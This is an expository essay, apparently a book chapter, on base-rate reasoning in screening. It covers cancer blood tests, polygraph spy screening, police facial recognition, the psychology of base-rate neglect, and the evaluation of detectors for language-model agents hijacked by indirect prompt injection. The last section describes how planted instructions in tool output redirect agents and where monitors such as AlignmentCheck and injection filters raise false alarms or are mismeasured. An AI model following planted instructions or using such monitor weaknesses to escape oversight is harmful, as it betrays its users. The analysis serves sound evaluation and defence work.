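High precision also doesn't prove that a screening programme improves anyone's health. NHS-Galleri, a randomised trial in England, gave 142,250 people aged 50 to 77 either standard screening or standard screening plus three annual Galleri tests. Its main aim was to reduce diagnoses of 12 cancers at stages III and IV, the two most advanced. LabMedica's *GRAIL Presents Full Results from NHS-Galleri Trial at ASCO 2026* (2026) reports that the trial failed to meet this aim. The rate of these diagnoses in the Galleri group was 1.03 times the rate in the standard screening group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.92 to 1.14.

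The trial's supporters point to a secondary result, a fall in stage IV diagnoses, which CLP Magazine's *Galleri multi cancer blood test reduces Stage IV diagnoses NHS trial* puts at 22% in the second round and 26% in the third. An investigator quoted in University of Exeter's *Screening with a multi-cancer blood test reduced the most advanced cancers* considers this clinically meaningful because the outlook for many cancers is much worse at stage IV. That could be right, but the trial had planned to judge the test on stages III and IV together, and a fall in stage IV diagnoses doesn't establish that fewer people will die.

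### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

A polygraph records a person's heart rate and other bodily responses to an examiner's questions, and the examiner judges from the recordings whether the person is lying. The US Department of Energy used polygraphs to screen staff at its laboratories, some of whom work with nuclear secrets. A committee of scientists reviewed the evidence in the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003).

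The committee imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a polygraph with an accuracy index (the same measure as the AUROC) of 0.90. An examiner can count a person as failing on weak signs of deception or only on strong ones. The committee worked out the results for one threshold of each kind:

| | Fails people on weak signs | Fails people only on strong signs |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
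| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Precision | 0.5% | 4.9% |

With the first threshold, investigators have to find eight spies among the 1,606 people who failed. With the second, the test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but eight of the ten spies keep their jobs and access to secrets. The committee concluded that the choice between these thresholds was unacceptable and that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees.

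The second threshold has almost the same false positive rate as the Galleri test, about 0.4%, but its precision is only 5%, compared with 60% for Galleri. Galleri's precision is higher because it detects about twice as large a share of its targets, and because cancer was about 14 times as common in PATHFINDER 2 as spies are in the committee's example.

The example assumes a more accurate polygraph than the evidence supports. The National Research Council found a median accuracy index of 0.86 in laboratory data and expected the figure for real screening to be lower. Most of the studies asked volunteers to lie about a specific incident, such as a mock crime. In employee screening, examiners have to ask general questions, such as whether the person has ever revealed classified information, and an honest employee may be unsure of the true answer. Innocent people also react physically for other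 reasons, including anxiety about the test. Some evidence suggests that truthful people can react the way examiners expect liars to if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others already believe they are guilty.

The assumed rate of one spy in 1,000 employees may also be too high. The committee noted that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history, though there may have been others it never caught. If the true rate were one in 100,000, a test using the threshold for strong signs would fail about 390 loyal agents and have a one-in-five chance of catching the single spy.

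The polygraph's success in criminal investigations can make it look better suited to screening than it is. Suppose police test suspects who are each 50% likely to be guilty, using a polygraph test that has an accuracy index of 0.80 and catches half of the liars. By the National Research Council's calculation, 81% of the suspects who fail are guilty. If an employer uses the same test on a workforce with one spy in 1,000, only 0.4% of those who fail are spies.

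### What a pass is worth

American agencies seem to have chosen thresholds that fail few people. The Defense Department reported that 290 of 8,784 people who took a counterintelligence polygraph, about 3%, reacted significantly or volunteered substantive information. After discovering that its agent Robert Hanssen was a spy, the FBI tested about 700 staff and said that fewer than 1% had unresolved results. The committee inferred that most major spies who took tests like these would pass. Hanssen spied for 15 years, and the committee doubted that three polygraphs in that time would have exposed him before he did considerable damage.

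Officials at several agencies nevertheless told committee members that a person who passed was "cleared" of suspicion. In the table, with the threshold for strong signs, eight of the 9,959 people who pass are spies, so a pass lowers the probability that someone is a spy only from 0.10% to 0.08%. Managers who relax other precautions after a pass may leave the organisation less secure than if nobody had taken the test.

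A failed polygraph can do serious harm if it is left unresolved. A commission led by the former FBI director William Webster reported that the CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases and had in effect suspended the officers concerned, some for years, with "a devastating effect on morale". A woman with a false positive mammogram usually gets an answer after more imaging or a biopsy, but no comparable test could clear these officers, because investigators who find no sign of spying may have missed it.

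The Webster commission recommended limiting the polygraph to staff who might pose the greatest risk to national security. The National Research Council agreed but said that testing fewer people would not make any one positive result more reliable. That is true if the smaller group has the same proportion of spies as the whole workforce. If foreign governments concentrate their recruiting on people with the most sensitive access, that group would have a higher proportion of spies, and testing it would have higher precision. Choosing whom to test can therefore improve precision only if the criterion is related to the chance of being a spy. Choosing people because they could do more damage is also reasonable, because it concentrates testing where a missed spy would do the most harm.

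### Deterrence and admissions

Defenders of polygraph screening can accept this arithmetic and still argue the programme is worthwhile. Employees who expect to face a polygraph may decide not to spy, and people with something to hide may not apply. Some people confess during the examination or when an examiner confronts them with the result. None of these benefits requires the machine to be accurate, as long as employees believe it is.

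The National Research Council thought polygraphs likely had some value of this kind, based on field reports and indirect scientific evidence, but it found strikingly little scientific evidence on what produces or inhibits deterrence. The evidence that polygraphs prompt admissions is somewhat stronger, because agencies record people volunteering information. But the Defense Department's 290 cases combine people who reacted with people who disclosed something, and the total doesn't show how serious the disclosures were or whether an ordinary interview would have produced them.

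Deterrence also lowers a programme's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, so low precision does not show that the screening is useless. If the threat of a polygraph persuades half of the would-be spies to give up, the workforce has half as many spies but about the same number of loyal employees who fail the test. Precision falls by almost half even though the programme is working.

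Deterrence depends on employees overestimating how well the test works, but the people who run security may come to overestimate it too. The committee listed the dangers of such overconfidence, including false reassurance, wasted money and the loss of skilled staff who come under suspicion or fear they will. A test that flags very few people would also probably miss a spy who is not deterred and does not confess.

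Another defence is that the polygraph is only one source of information among several. The committee recommended something similar if agencies kept using the polygraph. A failed test could trigger a detailed investigation, but nobody should lose their job because of the test alone. On the committee's figures, the strict threshold flags 41 people, about one in 20 of them a spy, which is nearly 50 times the rate in the workforce. Investigators could usefully start with those people if the polygraph were as accurate as the example assumes. The committee saw good theoretical reasons to combine the polygraph with other screening methods but found no serious investigation of how well such a combination works.

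The dispute continued after the report. Congress had directed the Department of Energy to revise its programme in light of the report, but the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed options ranging from expanding polygraph screening to abolishing it.

### Faces in a London crowd

Some security screening produces few false alarms despite a very low base rate. London's Metropolitan Police uses live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with photographs on a watchlist. Officers decide whether to stop anyone the software flags. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) attributes 962 arrests to the system between September 2024 and September 2025. According to BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, the force scanned more than three million faces in that period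 and put its false alert rate at 0.0003%. That works out at about ten false alerts.

That is roughly one arrest for every 3,100 faces scanned, so the people arrested were rarer than the spies in the polygraph example. If each arrest followed a correct match, at least 99% of the alerts identified the right person. The false positive rate is about one in 300,000, which is about 50,000 times lower than the polygraph's at the threshold that catches eight spies. The Metropolitan Police's later statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, reports a similar rate, with 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in a year.

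These numbers come from the force itself, which counts an alert as correct if it matches the right face, even if the police don't want to arrest that person. In response to the 2025 report, the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. If so, fewer than half of the alerts were correct in the sense many people would assume. The arrest and false alert figures also don't show how many people on the watchlist walked past without setting off an alert.

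False alerts may affect some groups more than others. BBC News reports that eight of the ten false alerts involved people from black ethnic backgrounds. The force said the sample was very small and no demographic imbalance was statistically significant. With ten alerts, statistical significance depends heavily on what share of the people passing the cameras were black. If half were, eight or more of the ten alerts would involve black people by chance about one time in 18, and if a fifth were, this would happen less than once in 10,000.

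Facial recognition has a low false positive rate because its task is much easier than the polygraph's. It compares a face with a photograph, whereas a polygraph examiner tries to infer what someone has done or intends to do from physical reactions that innocent people also have. The police use other evidence to decide who goes on the watchlist. Facial recognition can find the people on that list, but it can't identify a dangerous person who isn't on it.

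The National Research Council also expected polygraphs to do better when examiners could ask about specific facts. Its example was screening detainees in Afghanistan for members of al-Qaeda by asking about the layout of training camps, which few outsiders would know. The base rate would be higher than in an American laboratory, too, since a sizable proportion of the detainees might be members.

### Why spies are harder to screen for than tumours

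Patients have good reason to cooperate with medical screening, and tumours can't learn to evade it, but spies can prepare for a polygraph. The National Research Council found that people can deliberately alter every physical response a polygraph measures, which apparently allowed liars to pass in some laboratory conditions. Nobody knew whether this would also fool examiners trained to notice it, but major spies have the most reason to learn how, and often have a foreign government to help them. A detection rate measured on untrained volunteers may therefore be too high for the people the test is meant to catch. Wanted people can also adapt to facial recognition, if only by covering their faces or avoiding streets where the police have set up cameras.

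Doctors can also find out how often they are wrong. Onega and colleagues could count the cancers that radiologists missed, because a registry recorded the women's later diagnoses. The same records provided the base rate and let clinics compare radiologists. But if a cancer took more than a year to appear, the negative reading would have counted as correct.

The committee had to invent its population of 10,000 because nobody knows how many spies work in a real agency. Field studies of polygraphs often lack independent evidence of who was lying, and sometimes the examination itself influenced the outcome, for instance when a suspect confessed after failing. A guilty person who passed and never confessed could easily go into the data as a correct result, which makes the test look more accurate than it is. In an agency's records, too, a spy who passes and is never caught looks just like a loyal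 employee.

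## Do people and language models really ignore base rates?

Since the early 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people use base rates, usually by giving them a base rate and some evidence about one case and asking for a probability. Early results suggested that people ignore base rates almost completely. Later work found that people's answers depend a lot on how the experimenter presents the problem, and that people searching for rare objects make nearly the opposite mistake.

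### Engineers, lawyers and taxicabs

In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), Kahneman and Tversky told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. They told another 86 people that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from the hundred, and judged how likely each man was to be an engineer. One described Jack, a careful, conservative father of four who liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

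However strongly Jack's description suggests an engineer, it has the same likelihood ratio in both groups. By Bayes' theorem, the second group's odds that he is an engineer should therefore be about 5.4 times the first group's, which is the ratio of their prior odds, (70/30) / (30/70). If the first group gives a man a 50% chance of being an engineer, the second should give him about 84%. The groups' average answers were 50% and 55%.

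The participants understood the proportions. When asked about a man drawn at random, with no description, the two groups correctly answered 30% and 70%. The researchers also described a man named Dick as able, motivated and well liked, deliberately giving no clue to his job. Both groups put him at 50%, so even a description with no useful information was enough to make them drop the base rate.

Kahneman and Tversky argued that this happens because people judge by resemblance, and Jack resembles their idea of an engineer to the same degree however many engineers there are. In another experiment, 114 psychology graduate students read a sketch of Tom W., an orderly and unsociable student. More than 95% thought he was more likely to be studying computer science than humanities or education, although other participants estimated that humanities and education together had about three times as many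 students. The graduate students relied on the sketch even though it supposedly came from a type of personality test that they considered poor.

The taxicab problem has no personality description and gives all the probabilities as numbers. A cab hits someone at night in a city where 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue, and a court finds that he identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. The odds that the cab was Blue are (0.15 × 0.8) to (0.85 × 0.2), or 12 to 17, a probability of 41%. *Causal Schemata in Judgments Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1977) reports that several hundred people had answered versions of this question, and that the median and most common answers were both 80%. When Bar-Hillel tried it with the colours swapped, 36% of her participants said 80% and only about 10% gave an answer close to 41%.

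Bar-Hillel thinks people leave out the base rate because they believe it is irrelevant. She cites an experiment by Lyon and Slovic, who offered participants written arguments that only the base rate mattered, that only the witness mattered, or that both did. Half chose the argument for the witness alone, even though they were also given the correct one.

A small change to the problem makes people use the base rate much more. In the second version below, the two companies are about the same size, but Green cabs have 85% of the accidents. The calculation is identical. Tversky and Kahneman gave the first version to 69 people and the second to 72:

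| Answer | 85% of cabs are Green | 85% of cab accidents involve Green cabs |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (the witness alone) | 45% | 18% |
| 15% (the base rate alone) | 7% | 18% |
| Something in between | 35% | 60% |

The median answer to the second version was 55%, much closer to 41%. A high accident rate suggests that Green drivers are reckless, which makes any particular Green cab more likely to be the culprit. People set aside the number of Green cabs because they can't infer anything from it about a particular driver. If this is right, people screening for hostile agents would tend to forget that only one agent in 1,000 is hostile, since that fact describes the population and not the agent they are screening. They would be more likely to remember that agents from a certain source often attack.

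Once people have formed a picture of someone, they may also be slow to change it. Tversky and Kahneman told the graduate students that Tom W. was in fact training to teach disabled children, and asked them to explain his choice. Only 21% expressed any doubt about the sketch. The others found ways to fit the new fact to it, for instance by attributing his choice to a need for dominance. Being asked to explain the choice may have discouraged doubt. But an investigator looking into a flagged employee is in a similar position, and might explain away innocent behaviour just as easily.

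### Doctors and test results

Even doctors, who interpret test results for a living, can ignore base rates. In 1978, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys asked 60 doctors and students at Harvard Medical School how likely it is that someone who tests positive for a disease has it, if the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test has a false positive rate of 5%. If the test catches every case, the answer is about 2%. Eleven of the 60 gave that answer, while 27 said 95%, and the average was 56%.

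Some respondents may have misread the question. The question didn't give the detection rate, and "false positive rate" can be misread in the same way as Axelsson's "false alarm rate". Anyone who took that term to mean the share of positive results that are wrong would be correct to answer 95%.

This excuse is weaker for the mammography problem that David Eddy published in 1982. In it, 1% of women have breast cancer, and a mammogram is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. A woman with a positive mammogram therefore has a 7.8% chance of having cancer. Eddy reported that about 95 out of 100 doctors put the chance at around 75%, close to the 80% detection rate. They seem to have estimated how often women with cancer test positive, instead of how often women who test positive have cancer. The sample was informal, so the figure of 95 is rough.

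### The same problem in counts

In 1995, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argued that people got such problems wrong largely because the problems were stated in percentages. Eddy's problem can be restated in counts, which they call natural frequencies. Ten out of every 1,000 women have breast cancer. Eight of those ten have a positive mammogram, and so do 95 of the 990 women without cancer. It is now fairly easy to see that 8 of the 103 women with a positive mammogram have cancer. Across 15 problems of this kind, participants were right 16% of the time with percentages and 46% of the time with counts.

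These counts help because they already include the base rate, so the reader only has to do one addition and one division. The eight is small because only ten women had cancer. Counts such as "80 out of 100 women with cancer and 96 out of 1,000 women without it" would not help in the same way, because the sizes of the two groups don't reflect how common cancer is.

Later research supports the effect, but people still get most problems wrong even with natural frequencies. In a 2017 meta-analysis of two decades of such experiments, McDowell and Jacobs found that people solved about 4% of problems with percentages and 24% with natural frequencies.

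People can also make better use of base rates when they see for themselves how a case was selected. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank reused the engineer-lawyer problem but had participants draw the descriptions themselves, instead of only reading that they had been drawn at random. The participants' answers moved closer to what Bayes' theorem requires.

### Koehler's objections

In a 1996 review, the psychologist Jonathan Koehler argued that people rarely ignore base rates altogether. Usually they give them too little weight. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's own studies, people read about a hardworking but incurious student called David and estimated how likely he was to have won a scholarship. The median answer was 25% when 5% of his school's seniors had won one, and 50% when 40% had. People clearly used the base rate, but the odds implied by their answers rose only threefold between the two versions,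 while the prior odds rose nearly thirteenfold.

People who give the base rate some weight, but too little, will still get a badly wrong answer when they screen a large population for very rare hostile agents. Tversky and Kahneman note that even a base rate as extreme as 1 to 99 has only a small effect on people's answers, and that the errors are largest at such extremes.

Koehler also objected that the textbook answers often depend on a base rate that nobody has in real life. The 41% answer to the cab problem is correct only if the share of Blue cabs in the city is also their share among the cabs that could have been on that road that night. If half the cabs there were Blue, the popular answer of 80% would be correct. A participant who doubts that the city-wide figure applies isn't necessarily committing a fallacy. The objection is weaker for the problem about engineers and lawyers, because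 the researchers told participants which set the descriptions came from.

In 1983, the psychologist Michael Birnbaum pointed out another difficulty, which concerns the witness. The court tested him on equal numbers of Blue and Green cabs, but Blue cabs are uncommon in his city, so he might want stronger evidence before he calls a cab Blue. Suppose that on the street he says "Blue" for 60% of Blue cabs and only 5% of Green ones. The probability that he is right when he says "Blue" is then 68%, not 41%. Experiments on visual search have tested whether people really do require stronger evidence when something becomes rare.

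### Missing what is rare

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of the research, describes two changes in observers' behavior when targets are rare. They become less willing to report a target, which lowers both their detection rate and their false positive rate. They also look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there.

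The first change can be rational. Someone who wants to make as few errors as possible should report a target only if the likelihood ratio of the evidence exceeds the odds against a target being there, which are 1 to 1 when half of the pictures contain a target and 99 to 1 when only 1% do. This rule treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If 1% of bags contain a knife, but missing one is 99 times as bad as opening a harmless bag, the two factors cancel, and a screener should be as ready to report a knife as someone in the 50% condition who considers both errors equally bad. Giving up the search early is harder to defend when a miss is so much worse than a false alarm, because the screener never gets the evidence.

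Professionals make the same mistake. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested screeners on X-ray images of baggage. The screeners searched five sets of bags, and banned objects were rare in all but the fourth, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. The screeners were better at finding the objects in the fourth set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth.

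Radiologists seem to be affected as well. A news report, *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, describes how researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half of the women had cancer, and missed 12%. The images were the same, so the clinical cases can't have been harder. The rarity of cancer in normal screening may not explain the whole difference, though, since a radiologist in an experiment can flag a doubtful image without sending a real woman for more tests.

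The frequency of each kind of target may matter, as well as the overall frequency of targets. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on people playing an airport-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A guard who is used to finding one kind of threat could therefore overlook an unusual one.

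People don't always miss targets more often when the targets are rarer. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no such increase, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. In another experiment, observers who could correct their last answer caught their own mistakes, which suggests that some misses are hasty responses rather than failures to see.

Where the effect does appear, it is hard to remove, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls it particularly stubborn. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people search in pairs and forcing them to slow down. The only one that improved the detection of rare targets was adding short bursts in which targets were common and observers learned whether each answer was right, but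 this also produced more false alarms.

### How rarity can cause both errors

When threats are rare, people put too much faith in a single alarm yet also fail to notice threats, probably because they meet the base rate in different ways. Someone judging one alarm has specific evidence to think about and knows the base rate, at best, as a written figure. A screener who has looked at thousands of harmless bags has learned the base rate from experience and searches the next bag expecting it to be harmless too.

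The same person could make both errors at different times. A new security officer might treat the first alarm as near-proof of an attack and, after a hundred false alarms, dismiss a real one without looking. Axelsson expected the later dismissals. None of the experiments above followed people through both stages, so the sequence is a plausible guess. It suggests that reminding staff how rare attacks are could make them more sensible about individual alarms but less thorough when they search.

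Feedback seems to determine how people's errors change when targets become rarer. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had people search for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 80% of displays in some blocks and 20% in others. The 106 people who learned after each display whether they were right missed more targets when targets were rarer. The 98 people who got no feedback didn't miss noticeably more when targets were rarer, but they raised more false alarms. Cox suggests that without feedback, people may suspect that they are missing targets and start to see them more readily.

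This is a short conference abstract, and a target that appears in 20% of displays is hardly rare. But the second condition resembles counterintelligence, where nobody learns which of the people who passed were spies. Investigators might therefore become more suspicious as spies become rarer, although a lower base rate should make them less suspicious.

### Language models

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are trained on huge amounts of text, including decades of writing about these experiments. A model that answers 41% to the cab problem may have calculated that figure or repeated it from its training text. Textbook problems are therefore weak evidence of how a model would handle a new case.

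*CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 paper by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi as showing that GPT-4 neglects base rates about as often as people do. That paper's abstract instead emphasizes that when models answered incorrectly, their errors often differed from human ones. GPT-4 is also more than three years old, so neither reading is much evidence about current models.

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) includes a question labelled "base rate neglect" that doesn't test whether a model uses base rates. The question describes Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The first has to be at least as likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A model can therefore answer correctly without knowing how common bank tellers or feminists are.

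A better test makes the model supply the base rate itself. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) uses a scenario in which a man or a woman performs surgery, and the question is which of them is more likely to be a doctor. In an earlier study by Cao and colleagues, people combined their prior beliefs with the evidence accurately, in sharp contrast to the cab problem. The "hypocrisy" is that people criticise others for making the same judgment. The models behaved similarly, as the title indicates. The researchers compared 294 people with 420 responses each from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced.

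Repeated responses from one model all come from the same system, so they are not like answers from 420 different people. More importantly, this kind of test checks whether a judge's final answer fits the judge's own prior belief, and that belief can be wrong. A model that assumed half of all agents were hostile could update correctly after every alarm and still accuse many benign agents.

Another approach is to check whether a model brings up base rates without a reminder. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) includes instructions for using one model to find each place where another's written reasoning brings in a prior probability. Remarks about how common a condition is count, as do remarks that a low prior calls for strong evidence, but plain facts, such as that the heart pumps blood, don't. This could show whether a model considers the base rate at all, as people judging David's scholarship did, but not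 whether it gives the base rate enough weight.

None of these studies had a model judge whether a counterpart is hostile. Kahneman and Tversky's design would adapt well to that question. An experimenter could show a model a record of past encounters and then an alarm about a new agent, changing only the share of hostile agents in the record. If the odds of hostility in the record doubled, the model's odds for the new agent should double too. The experimenter would not need to know the correct probability for that agent, because the alarm's likelihood ratio cancels out when comparing the model's two answers, as the ratio for Jack's description did.

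## Why do detectors score better in tests than in use?

Judging an alarm correctly requires knowing the detector's detection rate and false positive rate, which usually come from a test that its developers or an academic team ran. These tests tend to overstate how well detectors work. They usually contain a far higher proportion of hostile cases than the detector would meet in use, which inflates precision. Their benign cases are often unrealistically easy to recognise, so the measured false positive rate is too low. Many tests also have too few benign cases to measure a low false positive rate.

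### Test sets full of attacks

An AI agent built on a language model carries out a user's tasks by calling tools, such as a mail client or a payment service, and reading what they return. An attacker can plant instructions in the returned text, such as an email, and the agent may follow them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. A hijacked agent counts as hostile here because it does harm, even though its owner never intended any. Several research teams have built detectors that check the record of an agent's tool calls and flag sessions in which an attacker seems to have taken over.

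In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (October 2026), Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of such detectors. In the test sets that mixed hostile and benign cases, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, and no evaluation varied that share. The audit was not a systematic review and may have missed some work. In real use, successful hijacks are probably a small share of sessions, though nobody knows how small.

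Abbasi and colleagues then tested several detectors themselves. One was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that scored each session from the tools the agent had called and from features such as the number of calls. They ran it on AgentDrift, a public collection of synthetic sessions, using 831 hijacked sessions and 825 benign ones. With a threshold they had set on separate training data, it flagged 77.1% of the hijacked sessions and 19.2% of the benign ones. If 2% of sessions are hijacked, then in every 1,000 sessions:

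correct alerts = 20 × 0.771 = 15.4

false alerts = 980 × 0.192 = 188.2

precision = 15.4 / (15.4 + 188.2) = 0.076

That is about 12 false alerts for every correct one. The same two rates give very different precisions at other shares of hijacked sessions, including the highest and lowest in the audit:

| Hijacked sessions | Precision |
|---|---|
| 86.3% (highest share in the audit) | 96% |
| 50% (about the share in the AgentDrift test) | 80% |
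| 16.5% (lowest share in the audit) | 44% |
| 2% | 7.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% |

A team needs many attacks in a test set to measure the detection rate well. But it is a mistake to read precision straight off that test set instead of recalculating it for a realistic base rate. Discarding attacks until only 2% are left is a poor solution. An earlier version of the study did this, and one of its confidence intervals was about two and a half times as wide as with the recalculation.

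Security researchers had known about the problem for years when *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 machine-learning papers published at four leading security conferences over the previous decade. It found that 10% of the papers committed the base-rate fallacy and made no attempt to correct it. More than half used performance measures that were at least partly unsuitable, for instance because they hid the effect of attacks being rare.

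Arp and colleagues surveyed the papers' 135 authors, but only 49 replied. Of those, 77% agreed that the fallacy was frequent in security papers. The reviewers' figure of 10% may be lower because they counted papers that reported an unsuitable measure separately from papers that misinterpreted their results, and the authors did not. The papers discussed only 22% of the problems that the reviewers found. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a later survey of security research on language models, reports a figure of about 16% for a different list of problems.

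### What AUROC hides

The logistic regression has an AUROC of 0.879, so a random hijacked session scores higher than a random benign one 87.9% of the time, whether hijacks are common or rare. On average, 12.1% of the benign sessions rank above a hijacked one. With 20 hijacked sessions, that is two or three benign sessions if there are 20 benign ones in total, and about 119 if there are 980. An analyst working down the list would have to review those 119 before reaching a typical hijacked session.

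AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The area includes performance at false positive rates too high for practical use.

Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta. It gives a language model the original request and a record of what the agent has done, then asks whether the newest step serves some purpose other than the user's. One "yes" is enough to flag the whole session. They ran it with Llama 3.3, an open model, and with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger commercial one. Besides AgentDrift, they used AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded sessions from five language models. The last column assumes that 2% of sessions are hijacked:

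| Detector | Test data | AUROC | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | AgentDrift | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Neural network reading the sequence of calls | AgentDrift | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama | AgentDrift | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude | AgentDrift | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |
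| AlignmentCheck with Llama | AgentDojo | 0.930 | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude | AgentDojo | 0.934 | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

On AgentDojo, the two versions of AlignmentCheck have almost the same AUROC, but precision is 9.6% with Llama and 32.0% with Claude. Both catch about the same share of hijacked sessions, but the Llama version flags more than four times as many benign ones. The AUROC for Claude is rough because that version ranks sessions only by how many steps it flagged. Claude is the stronger model, but it isn't reliably better. On AgentDrift, it raises more false alarms than Llama, and its precision is only 5.4%.

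A precision-recall curve shows the problem much more clearly. It plots precision against the detection rate, or recall, and so shows what share of alerts would be false at any level of detection. The area under this curve, the AUPRC, falls with the base rate. For the logistic regression, it is 0.523 when 10% of sessions are hijacked, 0.232 at 2% and 0.156 at 1%, while the AUROC stays at 0.879. A precision-recall curve is still misleading if it comes from a test set with an unrealistic base rate, such as one where half the cases are attacks.

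McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that many researchers are wrong to conclude that AUPRC is the better measure whenever hostile cases are rare. They found 424 papers making this claim, 167 of them without a citation. AUROC and AUPRC both penalise a detector for ranking benign cases above hostile ones, but they weight these mistakes differently.

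Suppose a detector ranks 1,000 sessions, 20 of them hijacked, and places a benign session just above a hijacked one. Swapping the two raises AUROC by the same amount wherever they are in the list, but the gain in AUPRC depends heavily on their position. If they are in the top two places, the swap raises precision at the hijacked session from 50% to 100%. If they are at places 500 and 501, and the hijacked session is the last of the 20, the swap raises precision there from 3.99% to 4.00%.

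AUPRC therefore suits someone who will act only on the highest scores and finds false alarms expensive, such as a laboratory choosing a few molecules for costly trials. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when a missed case is much worse than a false alarm, or when nobody knows yet how people will use the detector. The rarity of hostile cases does not by itself determine which metric to use. McDermott and colleagues also show that AUPRC can favour improvements in whichever group has a higher rate of hostile cases. In simulations where the rate was 5% in one group and 1% in another, choosing models by AUPRC helped the first group much more, and in one version it made performance worse for the second. Their results on real data were weaker and more mixed.

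I think the objection is right about choosing between models, but it doesn't make AUROC a good guide to what share of alerts will be correct. McDermott and colleagues consider the precision-recall curve itself useful for informing the people who will deploy a detector. Those people need to know the precision at the threshold they will use and the base rate they expect, which neither AUROC nor the area under the precision-recall curve provides.

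### Benign cases that are too easy

The calculations so far use a fixed false positive rate, but that rate depends on which benign cases are in the test. Of the 825 benign AgentDrift sessions, 225 were hard negatives, benign cases that look much like hostile ones. The logistic regression flagged 38.7% of the hard negatives but only 11.8% of the ordinary benign sessions. With 2% of sessions hijacked, its precision would be 11.7% if all the benign sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. The published figure of 7.6% lies between the two because 27% of the benign sessions in the test were hard negatives.

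Changing the benign sessions from all hard to all ordinary improves precision about as much as making hijacks three times as common. Abbasi and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone who reports precision also describe the benign cases behind it and give the false positive rate for each kind.

Test cases can also be easy by accident. Another detector in the study looked at the words in each session. On AgentDrift it had an AUROC of 0.999 and raised no false alarms, because the software that generated the sessions had used different templates for hijacked and benign ones. In the training data, "2026" appeared in 74% of the benign sessions and only 5% of the hijacked ones. On AgentDojo, the same detector did about as well as guessing.

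Arp and colleagues had found a similar problem with Android malware. They trained a detector on benign apps from Google Play and malicious ones from Chinese app stores, and it caught 96.4% of the malicious apps. When the malicious apps also came from Google Play, it caught 84.6%. The detector had partly learned to tell the stores apart, and the address play.google.com was one of its strongest signs of a benign app.

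Filters that look for planted instructions in text before an agent reads it have the same weakness. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes a filter whose F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, was above 0.98 on held-out test data. The filter still flagged about a third of a set of benign, security-related prompts from public sources. Shire and Kim chose these prompts to provoke false alarms, so a third is not an estimate for ordinary use. Training on additional hard negatives, which are benign examples that resemble attacks, nearly eliminated false alarms on similar examples but left many on the public prompts.

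Filters can also misjudge ordinary text that differs from the text they were tested on. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen released filters on the output of agents' tools. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two benchmarks with no attacker present, so every flag was a false alarm. The false positive rates ranged from zero to over 90%. One filter flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages, so a team that had measured it on those pages would have expected one false alarm in 200. It flagged 30.1% of the tool outputs in AgentDojo and 66.9% of those in a simulated customer-service benchmark. Another filter rated the message "Password updated." as certain to be an attack.

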